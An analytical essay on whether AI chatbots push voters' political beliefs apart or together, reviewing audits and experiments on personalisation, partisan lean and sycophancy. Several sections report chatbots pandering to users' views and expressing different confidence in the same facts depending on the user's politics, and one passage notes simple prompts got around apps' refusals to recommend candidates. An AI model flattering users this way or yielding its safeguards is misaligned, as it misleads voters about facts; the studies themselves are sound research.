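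The literary scholar Hollis Robbins makes a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model is identical, and nobody's main work is to maintain public knowledge. Real societies have such people, and she compares them to grandmothers, who pass on what they know for the sake of younger relatives. If even a small fraction of the population did this regardless of AI, general knowledge could not fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove something similar for cases where AI itself produces knowledge, such as mathematics, where a program can check a proof. General knowledge then stays above zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

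A total collapse of public knowledge therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller loss remains plausible. In politics, journalists and government statisticians do much of the work Robbins has in mind. They don't do it to answer their own questions, so a good chatbot could reduce their readership and funding but wouldn't remove their motive.

### Fewer arguments on the page

Neither theory has much direct evidence yet, but there is good evidence that AI-written arguments vary less than human ones. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and asked five models from different companies to answer the same questions. Within each debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

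One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced essays in favor of keeping up basic hygiene but no longer aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly that argument. The others raised points such as cultural differences in what counts as clean and the religious meaning of purification rituals. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

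The human figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary people, since the newspaper invited the contributors and presumably wanted them to disagree. The models could also do better when Kim and colleagues asked for a diverse set of essays, and Gemini's arguments became more varied than the human ones. But a typical model still found only about half of the arguments people had made. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Someone who uses a chatbot to survey a debate is therefore most likely to miss the unusual arguments, and only a few people may have noticed a widely shared mistake.

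AI can also change an argument that a person has already written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Of those 55, 27 used it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. The chatbot may not have caused the whole difference, because participants decided how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

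A second experiment avoids that problem by starting from finished essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to three models. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models changed them a lot and in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which implies that the cars will eventually be adopted.

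### From narrower writing to narrower belief

People can write alike and still disagree. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models only their choice of words and sentence patterns. In the model, each writer's style becomes a blend of the one she prefers and that of the AI she uses. If everyone uses the same AI, their styles move closer together, and the more they value fitting in, the closer they get. Personalized AI can preserve the differences. Some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make writing easier to understand.

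Their results also complicate the idea that feedback makes people more alike. When developers retrain a shared AI on its users' writing, the common style drifts, but writers who conform to it to the same degree become no more alike than they would with an AI that never changed. In style, at least, people become similar because they share a model.

There is less evidence that people's beliefs change along with their writing. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment were more likely to report that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice, so at least some of them could tell the chatbot's writing from their own. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed disputed questions with a chatbot. Their opinions moved 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of people who had read fixed statements, a difference too small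 to distinguish from zero. The chatbot's stated position moved by 1.2 points, mostly toward the middle.

In the lock-in model's terms, those participants gave the chatbot's belief very little weight. But one conversation is a weak test, because people may come to trust a chatbot gradually. The chatbot's shift is not evidence of a large λ1 either, because it would have started the next user's conversation from its original position.

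Narrower writing could still affect beliefs indirectly. A voter who never uses a chatbot may read opinion articles by people who do. If those articles repeat the same two or three arguments, she is less likely to come across one that would change her mind.

### When the shared view is the better one

The strongest reply is that people who hold different beliefs are often just wrong in different ways. In the tariff example at the beginning, one shared answer reduced the average voter's error, at least at first, but made the average of all voters' beliefs less accurate. Whether that is better overall depends on whether people act individually, as patients do, or together, as voters do.

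People's views can also move in the same direction without becoming less accurate, and some of this movement may happen because people learn more about a subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared the effect of talking with language models to that of deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public studies and discusses an issue before answering. The conversations shifted people's beliefs in much the same way as the polls had. Deliberative polls are a respected way of finding out what people would think if they were better informed, though the similarity doesn't prove that the new beliefs were true. Renault and colleagues' experiment gives more direct support, since its AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate.

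Models can also learn from sources other than their users, including official statistics, scientific data, and machine-checkable proofs or computer programs. Qiu and colleagues list such sources, along with human fact-checking, among the forces that could prevent lock-in. In their model, however, giving the AI better evidence is not enough once the group is above the threshold, because the echo eventually outweighs any steady supply of new facts. The AI also has to rely less on what its users already believe (a lower λ1). The speed of learning may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that an AI can reliably improve what people learn if it updates slowly on their beliefs, but not if it updates too quickly.

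Developers can reduce their reliance on users most easily where they can check an answer some other way. A computer program passes or fails its tests whatever users think of it. No such test exists for whether the tariffs were worth their cost, so how a model learns to answer that question is likely to depend more on human opinion, including opinion that chatbots have already influenced.

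## Do chatbots tell different people different things?

Researchers have found that two voters can get different answers either because one chatbot adapts to each of them or because they use different chatbots. When ChatGPT gets a short, neutral question, it gives Democrats and Republicans nearly the same answer, even if it can draw on their earlier chats. Answers vary much more when the user argues. A few chatbots also lean in opposite directions regardless of who is asking.

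### What 160 ChatGPT users received

The best evidence on ordinary accounts is the audit by Princeton CITP. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this information with ChatGPT, and then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts. The questions included ones about the tariffs, the candidates' positions, a recent rally, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

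The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the slant of the answers without any indication of which had used memory. This let the researchers compare the answers ChatGPT gave a person with those it would have given her if it had much less information about her.

Turning memory on moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 toward the Democratic side and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 toward the Republican side, though the Republican shift might be chance. Together, these shifts put the two parties' answers 0.19 standard deviations apart, or about 0.15 points on the scale from −3 to +3. In the tariff example at the start, where each party got its own answer, the answers were 4 points apart.

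Suppose a voter compared 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer that used memory and one that didn't. The answer with memory would be at least a point closer to her party in 19 pairs and at least a point further away in 14. The other 67 pairs would differ by less than a point. She would have trouble noticing any pattern, since nearly as many of the larger differences would go against her party as toward it.

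ChatGPT also almost never told people how to vote. The raters found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. With memory on, the websites it cited were no more partisan and it described the candidates in the same tone, but the emphasis changed. For example, answers to Democrats named the Republican candidate first 56% of the time with memory off and 48% with it on.

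Memory changed answers most on questions about local election news, such as what had happened at a rally. When one answer in a pair used memory and the other didn't, 38% of pairs on these questions differed by a point or more, compared with 24% when both used the same setting. Answers to Republicans changed most on local news (0.31 standard deviations), and answers to Democrats changed most on voting advice (0.24). Splitting the results from only 160 people by party and question type makes them less reliable, and Princeton CITP warns that all its figures may change as it refines the analysis.

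The small average could hide a larger effect on a few people. Someone who has discussed politics with ChatGPT for a year has given it more information about their views than someone who asks it for recipes. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that an older version of ChatGPT remembered things inconsistently. They typed political statements into new accounts up to ten times, and it stored none of them. It saved a view on abortion only after they had discussed the subject at some length.

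Once the chatbot had stored a user's political views, its answers on other subjects changed too. The account with Republican views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the one with Democratic views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". This was a small qualitative test with three accounts, so it shows that a chatbot's memory of a user's politics can affect its answers on other subjects, but not how often that happens.

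### When the user argues

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results with simulated users. They had a DeepSeek model play five Americans: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. The characters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters never stated their ideology, but their opinions made it fairly obvious.

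According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. A later version of the abstract adds that the effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational characters.

The gap between 60–90% and Princeton's tiny shift has several likely causes. Princeton's participants were real people who may have told ChatGPT little about politics, while the simulated users had strong opinions and talked only about those. Bisbee and colleagues also told the simulated users to persuade the chatbot, and to end the chat with one codeword if they had succeeded and another if they decided they never would.

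That stopping rule makes agreement more likely. Suppose a chatbot gives a conciliatory reply one time in five, and the user stops at the first one and claims to have won the argument. Then 67% of conversations will have ended in apparent agreement by the fifth reply, and 89% by the tenth, even if the chatbot becomes no more agreeable.

Agreeing with a user's opinion is also different from favouring a party. In the experiment, the mainstream conservative believed that voter ID is a reasonable safeguard, and the progressive believed that elections are technically secure but distorted by money. A chatbot could accept both views without contradicting itself. The difference in confidence about identical claims is harder to excuse, because it would leave people with different beliefs about facts.

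Princeton's design is better evidence about ordinary use, because it used real accounts with their histories and allowed for chance. The simulations are more relevant to the minority who argue with a chatbot at length. We learn little from either about someone like Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it a lot about his politics, but he wanted its help and wasn't trying to change its views.

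In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with AI systems from six developers. The scripts differed only in the user's politics, which Timoneda assigned at random. In each script, the user revealed those politics in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, GPT agreed with everyone. Gemma, which Google releases for others to run, refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but it did not adopt the conservatives' views. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok also adapted its answers to users on gun control, a topic they hadn't mentioned before.

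On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user. Grok made the most concessions to climate sceptics. All six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that they adapt less on politics because of how their developers made them, not because they can't adapt.

If these results hold generally, chatbots adapt to their users more readily on questions of value than on settled facts. Two GPT users with different views on abortion could each think the chatbot agreed with them, while hearing much the same about the climate. This flattery might make both of them more certain of their views, but it would not give them different facts. Chatbots may give way more on facts when users persist. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which several turns of argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy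 as a direct question. This might be why Bisbee and colleagues found differences on factual claims too.

The current conversation also seems to affect a chatbot's answers more than its memory of old ones. In Timoneda's study, users stated their politics and then asked for an opinion in the same chat, and GPT took their side. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT had to infer a person's politics from older chats, and it barely changed its answers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and models.

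In many other studies, researchers tell the model about the user's politics. In 2023 Lazovich, a researcher at Northeastern University, told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation before asking about public figures, and left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about figures on the left. La Banca (2026) reports for the research agency FAPESP that a Brazilian team found several models mirror political views they have been told about. Few people begin a chat by announcing their party, so these tests are better evidence of how much models can adapt to a user's politics than of how much they usually do.

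### Differences between chatbots

People who never mention their politics can still get different answers if they use different chatbots. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for the *Washington Post* with more than two dozen questions on American politics. He limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Business Today* reports the results for four of the models.

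| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two were DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that gave left-leaning answers 70% of the time, and Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A conservative who switched to Arya to escape liberal chatbots would still have heard mostly liberal arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because its training data resemble its rivals'. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only the right-leaning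 position, which is also Elon Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at the company behind Grok intervened.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room to give context. A 30-word limit leaves little room to discuss a question such as whether to abolish the electoral college, but it can't fully explain the results, because Gemini's answers included both sides 93% of the time.

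Researchers led from Chalmers University of Technology reached a different conclusion about GPT before Sweden's 2026 election, according to *Forskare*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. They gave six models 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion articles and social media posts, on 107 political issues, such as whether the state should take over schools and whether it should cut taxes. The models produced roughly 148,000 texts, enough for each to have done every task on every issue three times.

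The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared the results with Swedish parties' positions in voting guides. Most models' texts were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no particular party. Grok's texts differed sharply from the others on migration, crime and gender.

GPT, the most one-sided model in the *Post*'s test, was the most neutral in the Swedish one. National politics may account for some of this. GPT-5.5's answers were for government health insurance for everyone and against the death penalty, positions that are on the left in the United States but would hardly stand out in Sweden. But the Swedish researchers also found that GPT's texts were the most balanced, which a different political centre can't explain. Longer texts probably gave it more room for opposing arguments, and the two teams may have tested different versions.

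The choice of measure matters just as much. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well models argued for each side when asked, and whether they refused one side more often. Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and GPT-5 89%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Grok and Claude are almost the same by that measure, so chatbots can differ a good deal in the arguments they volunteer while being about equally willing to make any argument a user requests.

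A chatbot's political slant may also change over time. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, and two colleagues asked Americans to judge models released by late summer 2025, and the respondents rated Grok the most left-wing (Free Systems, *AI's Political Architecture*). By May 2026, the company Forum AI had tested chatbots on 3,100 news questions and found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). Timoneda compared two releases of Grok directly and found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

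Chatbots also differ on plain facts unrelated to political party. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers to questions about voting 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61–66% of the time. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

In another audit, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. NPR reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked about a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Two neighbours with the same politics could therefore be given different registration deadlines if they used different chatbots.

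### What a forced choice measures

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races. It instructed them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, and the two agreed in fewer than 10% of races, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

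The low rate of agreement adds little to the other two figures. If every answer named a Democrat or a Republican, the models could have agreed on the Republican in at most 3% of races and on the Democrat in at most 8%, for a total of at most 11%.

A forced choice also turns a slight difference in preference into complete disagreement. Suppose one chatbot scores every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49, and another does the reverse. A voter who asked both to describe the candidates might not be able to tell their answers apart, but if she made them choose one, they would disagree in every race. Convovo's result therefore shows which way the two models lean, but not how strongly.

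Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces, which let programmers send questions to a model without the consumer app. In the app, the model also gets extra instructions from the company, and sometimes memory or different search tools. When Convovo asked the same question in the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to choose. The marketing company Evertune also found, in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, that none of six consumer products would endorse a candidate. Voters who ask different apps an ordinary question will mostly see descriptions of the same candidates with somewhat different emphasis.

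Parikh said, however, that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and led to recommendations much like the earlier ones. NPR's reporters also got around the refusals, but their lists of candidates matched the politics they had claimed to hold. A chatbot may therefore follow its own political lean when it has no information about the user, and the user's lean when it does.

Tests through the developer interface can sometimes reflect what people see on the web. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive when Innovating for the Public Good tested it through the interface. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers there and on the web and found them similar. That comparison concerned answers to voters' questions, so it doesn't show that forced recommendations would also match.

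Convovo's test is more useful for investigating the causes. With web search turned off, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. GPT's preference seems to come mostly from training, while Grok's depends on what it finds online. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers used a Christian conservative voter guide, 23% used the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action, and 41% used X.

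GPT also searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. This could affect even a user who never asks for a recommendation, because a comparison of two candidates looks different depending on which issues it covers. The comparison between the models is imperfect because every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

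A study of Japan's 2026 election also points to sources as a cause of political differences in chatbots' answers. Before the vote, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented voters and asked which of 11 parties each voter should support, collecting 36,300 answers. Some models drew on the Communist Party newspaper's website and classed it as news media. Letting a model search X moved its recommendations left, according to Stanford FSI's summary. X was one of the sources behind Grok's Republican choices in the United States, so searching X can apparently help different sides in different countries.

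### Whether people choose chatbots by party

Different chatbots would divide the parties only if supporters of each party chose different ones. Some evidence suggests they would if they had an obvious choice. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with two chatbots, one designed to lean left and the other right. In the experiment, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

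Whether people choose chatbots along partisan lines in real life is less clear. The closest evidence comes from X, where Renault and colleagues found that Grok's fact-checks attracted more Republicans and Perplexity's attracted more Democrats. But users could tag either bot in the same app, whereas a partisan chatbot elsewhere would also have to match ChatGPT on everyday tasks.

Hall offers another reason to doubt that people will sort themselves by party. He and his colleagues showed AI answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. This preference should help a company with a balanced chatbot, as long as people can recognize balance. People may be worse at judging answers that flatter them, as Cheng and colleagues found with personal conflicts.

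Even if Republicans moved to Grok and Democrats stayed with ChatGPT, they might not get consistently opposite answers. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. A chatbot's reputation can attract one party's supporters even if its answers differ from its rivals' on only a few subjects, such as migration or transgender rights. Supporters of the two parties would then hear different things mainly on those subjects.

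### Whether governments push chatbots apart

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't cover what the public uses, and companies could comply by giving officials a version with different instructions. Almost a year later, most of the models in the *Post*'s test still leaned left.

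Critics worry about who gets to define neutrality, and an opinion piece in The New Republic argues that the administration now does. It points out that the government cut off an AI company that had refused a Pentagon request, while giving a deal to the maker of Grok. Decisions like these could shape what chatbots tell the public without any law on the subject, because companies that want federal contracts have a reason to guess what officials would like to read.

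Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns of both government pressure on chatbots and models splitting along ideological lines. These dangers are somewhat at odds. If every large American company wants the government as a customer, government pressure will push their chatbots in the same direction and make them more alike. A new president could then push them all the other way. The split between Grok and its competitors seems to come more from Musk's wishes than from the government's.

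Governments are more likely to make chatbots differ between countries. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. An American and a Chinese citizen who ask their local chatbots about Taiwan are therefore likely to get different answers. In the *Post*'s test, however, DeepSeek's answers on American domestic politics were much like GPT's. Censorship can make chatbots differ on the subjects a government cares about without changing their answers on others.

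The same chatbot can also respond differently depending on the language of the question. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. The gap may reflect caution about a particular government, or safety systems that work differently in Russian.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful study would repeat the Princeton audit with several chatbots and with conversations of ordinary length. Volunteers could share past chats, and researchers could continue them with the user's political remarks left in, removed or reversed. If answers still differed by only a tenth or two of a point, personalization would be a weak cause of fragmentation. If they differed by a point or more on matters of fact, the worry would be much better founded.

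Researchers also need to separate what users want from what they believe, because most tests change both at once. A Republican who likes the tariffs but thinks they have raised prices might get a different answer from one who thinks they haven't. In Egorov and Sonin's theoretical model, from *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), AI advice is most distorted when a person's preferences and beliefs point in different directions. They show that researchers could measure how much an AI's advice responds to the facts by varying preferences and beliefs independently, even if they can't change the facts.

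One audit won't be enough, since companies can change a model or its instructions at any time. Chara Podimata of MIT, who helped run a large study of chatbots during the 2024 election, told Tech Brew (2025) that researchers should repeat such work at every US election. Researchers would also have to ask a representative sample of voters which chatbot they use for politics, because the gap between Grok and GPT matters little to public opinion if nearly everyone uses the same chatbot.

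## Do conversations with AI move people apart or together?

A chatbot can take a user's side and still leave her with a more moderate opinion. Suppose a voter is convinced that the tariffs were a triumph, and a chatbot tells her that they probably did slightly more good than harm. Researchers auditing the chatbot would count that answer as slanted toward her view. But it is also milder than her view, so if she moves toward it, she ends up closer to the people who disagree with her. To learn whether slanted answers divide people, researchers have to measure what people believe or choose afterward.

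### How far a reply has to lean

On the scale used earlier for beliefs about the tariffs, −3 means great harm and +3 means great benefit. Suppose a user at x gets a reply at bx. The number b shows how closely the reply follows her. At b = 0 everyone gets the same neutral reply, and at b = 1 each user hears her own opinion back. If she moves a fifth of the way toward the reply, her new opinion is

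x + (bx − x)/5 = x × (1 + (b − 1)/5).

This multiplies every user's opinion by the same number, so it also multiplies the distance between any two users by that number. The number is above 1 only if b is above 1, so opinions move apart only when the replies are more extreme than the users. The table shows two users who start at −1 and +1, 2 points apart.

| b | First reply to the user at +1 | Gap after one conversation | Gap after five |
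|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | +1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | +1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

A chatbot can also have a lean that doesn't depend on the user. If the reply is bx + c, everyone shifts by an extra c/5. This extra shift moves the average opinion but doesn't affect the gap between users.

In Princeton CITP's audit, ChatGPT's answers to Democrats and Republicans were about 0.15 points apart. For two voters who are 2 points apart, that makes b about 0.08. If people respond as the formula assumes, ordinary use of ChatGPT should move them closer together.

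People may not average a chatbot's opinion with their own, as the formula assumes. In the models by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues, the user treats a reply as further evidence. A voter at +2 who hears a mild argument for the tariffs would then have one more reason for her view, and she would move past +2 even though b is below 1. A voter who distrusts the chatbot might also move away from a mild reply. The algebra shows which replies could divide people if they average, but finding out whether they do requires experiments.

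### The *Financial Times* simulation

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), Burn-Murdoch concluded that every chatbot he tested nudges people away from extreme positions. He had earlier used survey data, which Language Log identifies as the Cooperative Election Study, to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. He then used the same data to test how the most popular chatbots affect political conversations.

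James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist who criticized the column in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Language models played the users, with beliefs taken from the survey, and discussed political subjects with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion by weighting her starting opinion at 80% and the chatbot's reply at 20%, the same fifth as in the formula above.

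Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most people to the right but made conservative hardliners more moderate. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered conversations toward the centre-left by similar amounts, which pushed most people slightly left but made those on the far left more moderate. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

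Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% has no basis, because Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of chatbots instructed to persuade, and its results don't support a uniform 20% shift toward whatever a chatbot says. Other evidence suggests that 20% is too high for political opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. If a typical participant started at 10 and the chatbot was arguing for 100, that is about 4% of the distance. The conspiracy dialogues did reduce belief by about a fifth, but those chatbots also had instructions to argue.

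A smaller weight would shrink Burn-Murdoch's effect without reversing it, because the direction depends only on b. Rosen-Birch's objection to using language models in place of people is more serious. As he describes the method, the simulation never measured whether anyone changed their mind. Burn-Murdoch assumed that users average their own view with the chatbot's and calculated the result. The simulation is therefore evidence of what chatbots say to people with different politics, but it can't show what those people go on to believe.

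Rosen-Birch also accuses the column of ignoring sycophancy. This is not quite fair, because Burn-Murdoch writes that his result holds after he accounts for sycophancy, and even when the chatbots know a user's political leanings. His result need not contradict *AI Pandering*, in which chatbots moved toward the user's view in most conversations, since a chatbot can move toward a hardliner's view and still be far more moderate than the hardliner.

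### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a sycophantic chatbot made people's choices more alike. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten tasks chosen at random from a set of thirty. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill, and deciding how many dull counting jobs to take on for pay. Nearly all the tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick them to produce a particular result.

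In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or toward sending little or nothing. They then decided alone in some tasks, and in others talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding. The ordinary version of the chatbot was instructed only to be friendly and concise. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

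The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered people in all thirty tasks. The instruction to build confidence raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people leaning one way and those leaning the other. Without a chatbot, the difference was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving toward each other by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on polarization. Sycophancy pushed people apart, but other influences outweighed it in the ordinary chatbot.

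Conlon and Schwardmann think this was useful information. A person who leans toward an option has probably thought of the reasons for it and overlooked some of the reasons against it. Suppose someone wants to do many counting jobs and has three reasons, such as the good hourly pay. The chatbot gives her two reasons in favour and one against, which is roughly the mix in the experiment. If she had already thought of both reasons in favour, she learns only the reason against. In one recorded conversation, the chatbot told a participant who wanted more jobs that they would bring in more money, but also that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect.

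This helps explain why the experiment and the theoretical models disagree. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the user counts every agreeable reply as further evidence, even if it contains no new information. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot mostly showed people sequences that fitted their guess, so they rarely saw anything that could correct them. A chatbot can still correct people while being sycophantic if it mentions some reasons on the other side.

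Other results from the experiment support the explanation. On tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had decided alone. The share of supporting considerations was also a better predictor than flattery of how far choices converged. As in the number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of content seems to matter more than its tone.

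The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks had only two options, and in such tasks anything that makes choices more random also makes the two sides look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with how sure people were about which option was better, the average reduction across all thirty tasks fell to 0.13. The chatbot also moderated people's choices more clearly than their confidence that their original leaning was right, which didn't fall significantly.

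### What the experts expected, and what users wanted

Few researchers had predicted this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices apart, and only 10% expected it to draw them together by as much as it did. Six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would draw people together and that sycophancy would work against this.

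The findings on what users want count against the argument that companies will profit from ever more flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but all three favour the ordinary chatbot. Participants also didn't seek out AI for the tasks in which it moved them apart, and the choices of people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those of people who used it less often.

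Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no significant trend after 2024, and so no evidence that companies are making chatbots steadily more sycophantic.

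### What three-minute tasks leave out

These decisions were unfamiliar, so few participants probably had strong opinions about them beforehand. In the task closest to everyday politics, people rated a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. They could change their minds about that without losing their friends' respect. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery could have stronger effects on questions that involve people's identities.

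Participants also moved on to a different task after each conversation, so a belief had no chance to build from one conversation to the next. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes how this can happen when a user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version. In terms of the formula, she may begin to argue for a stronger view than she holds. If her real opinion is +2 but she argues for +3, a reply at +2.4 is milder than her argument but more extreme than her belief, so moving toward it takes her opinion further from zero.

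The study's design may have made the chatbot more sycophantic than it is in ordinary use, because participants began with a ready-made, editable message saying which way they were leaning. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found sycophancy when users made a statement but almost none when they asked a question. Someone who asks how the tariffs affected employment may therefore get a less sycophantic answer than the participants did, while someone who says the tariffs failed may not.

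### Chatbots with instructions to agree

Chatbots can make people's political views more extreme and more certain if researchers tell the chatbots to agree with them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control and abortion. Chatbots that disagreed with users had the opposite effect.

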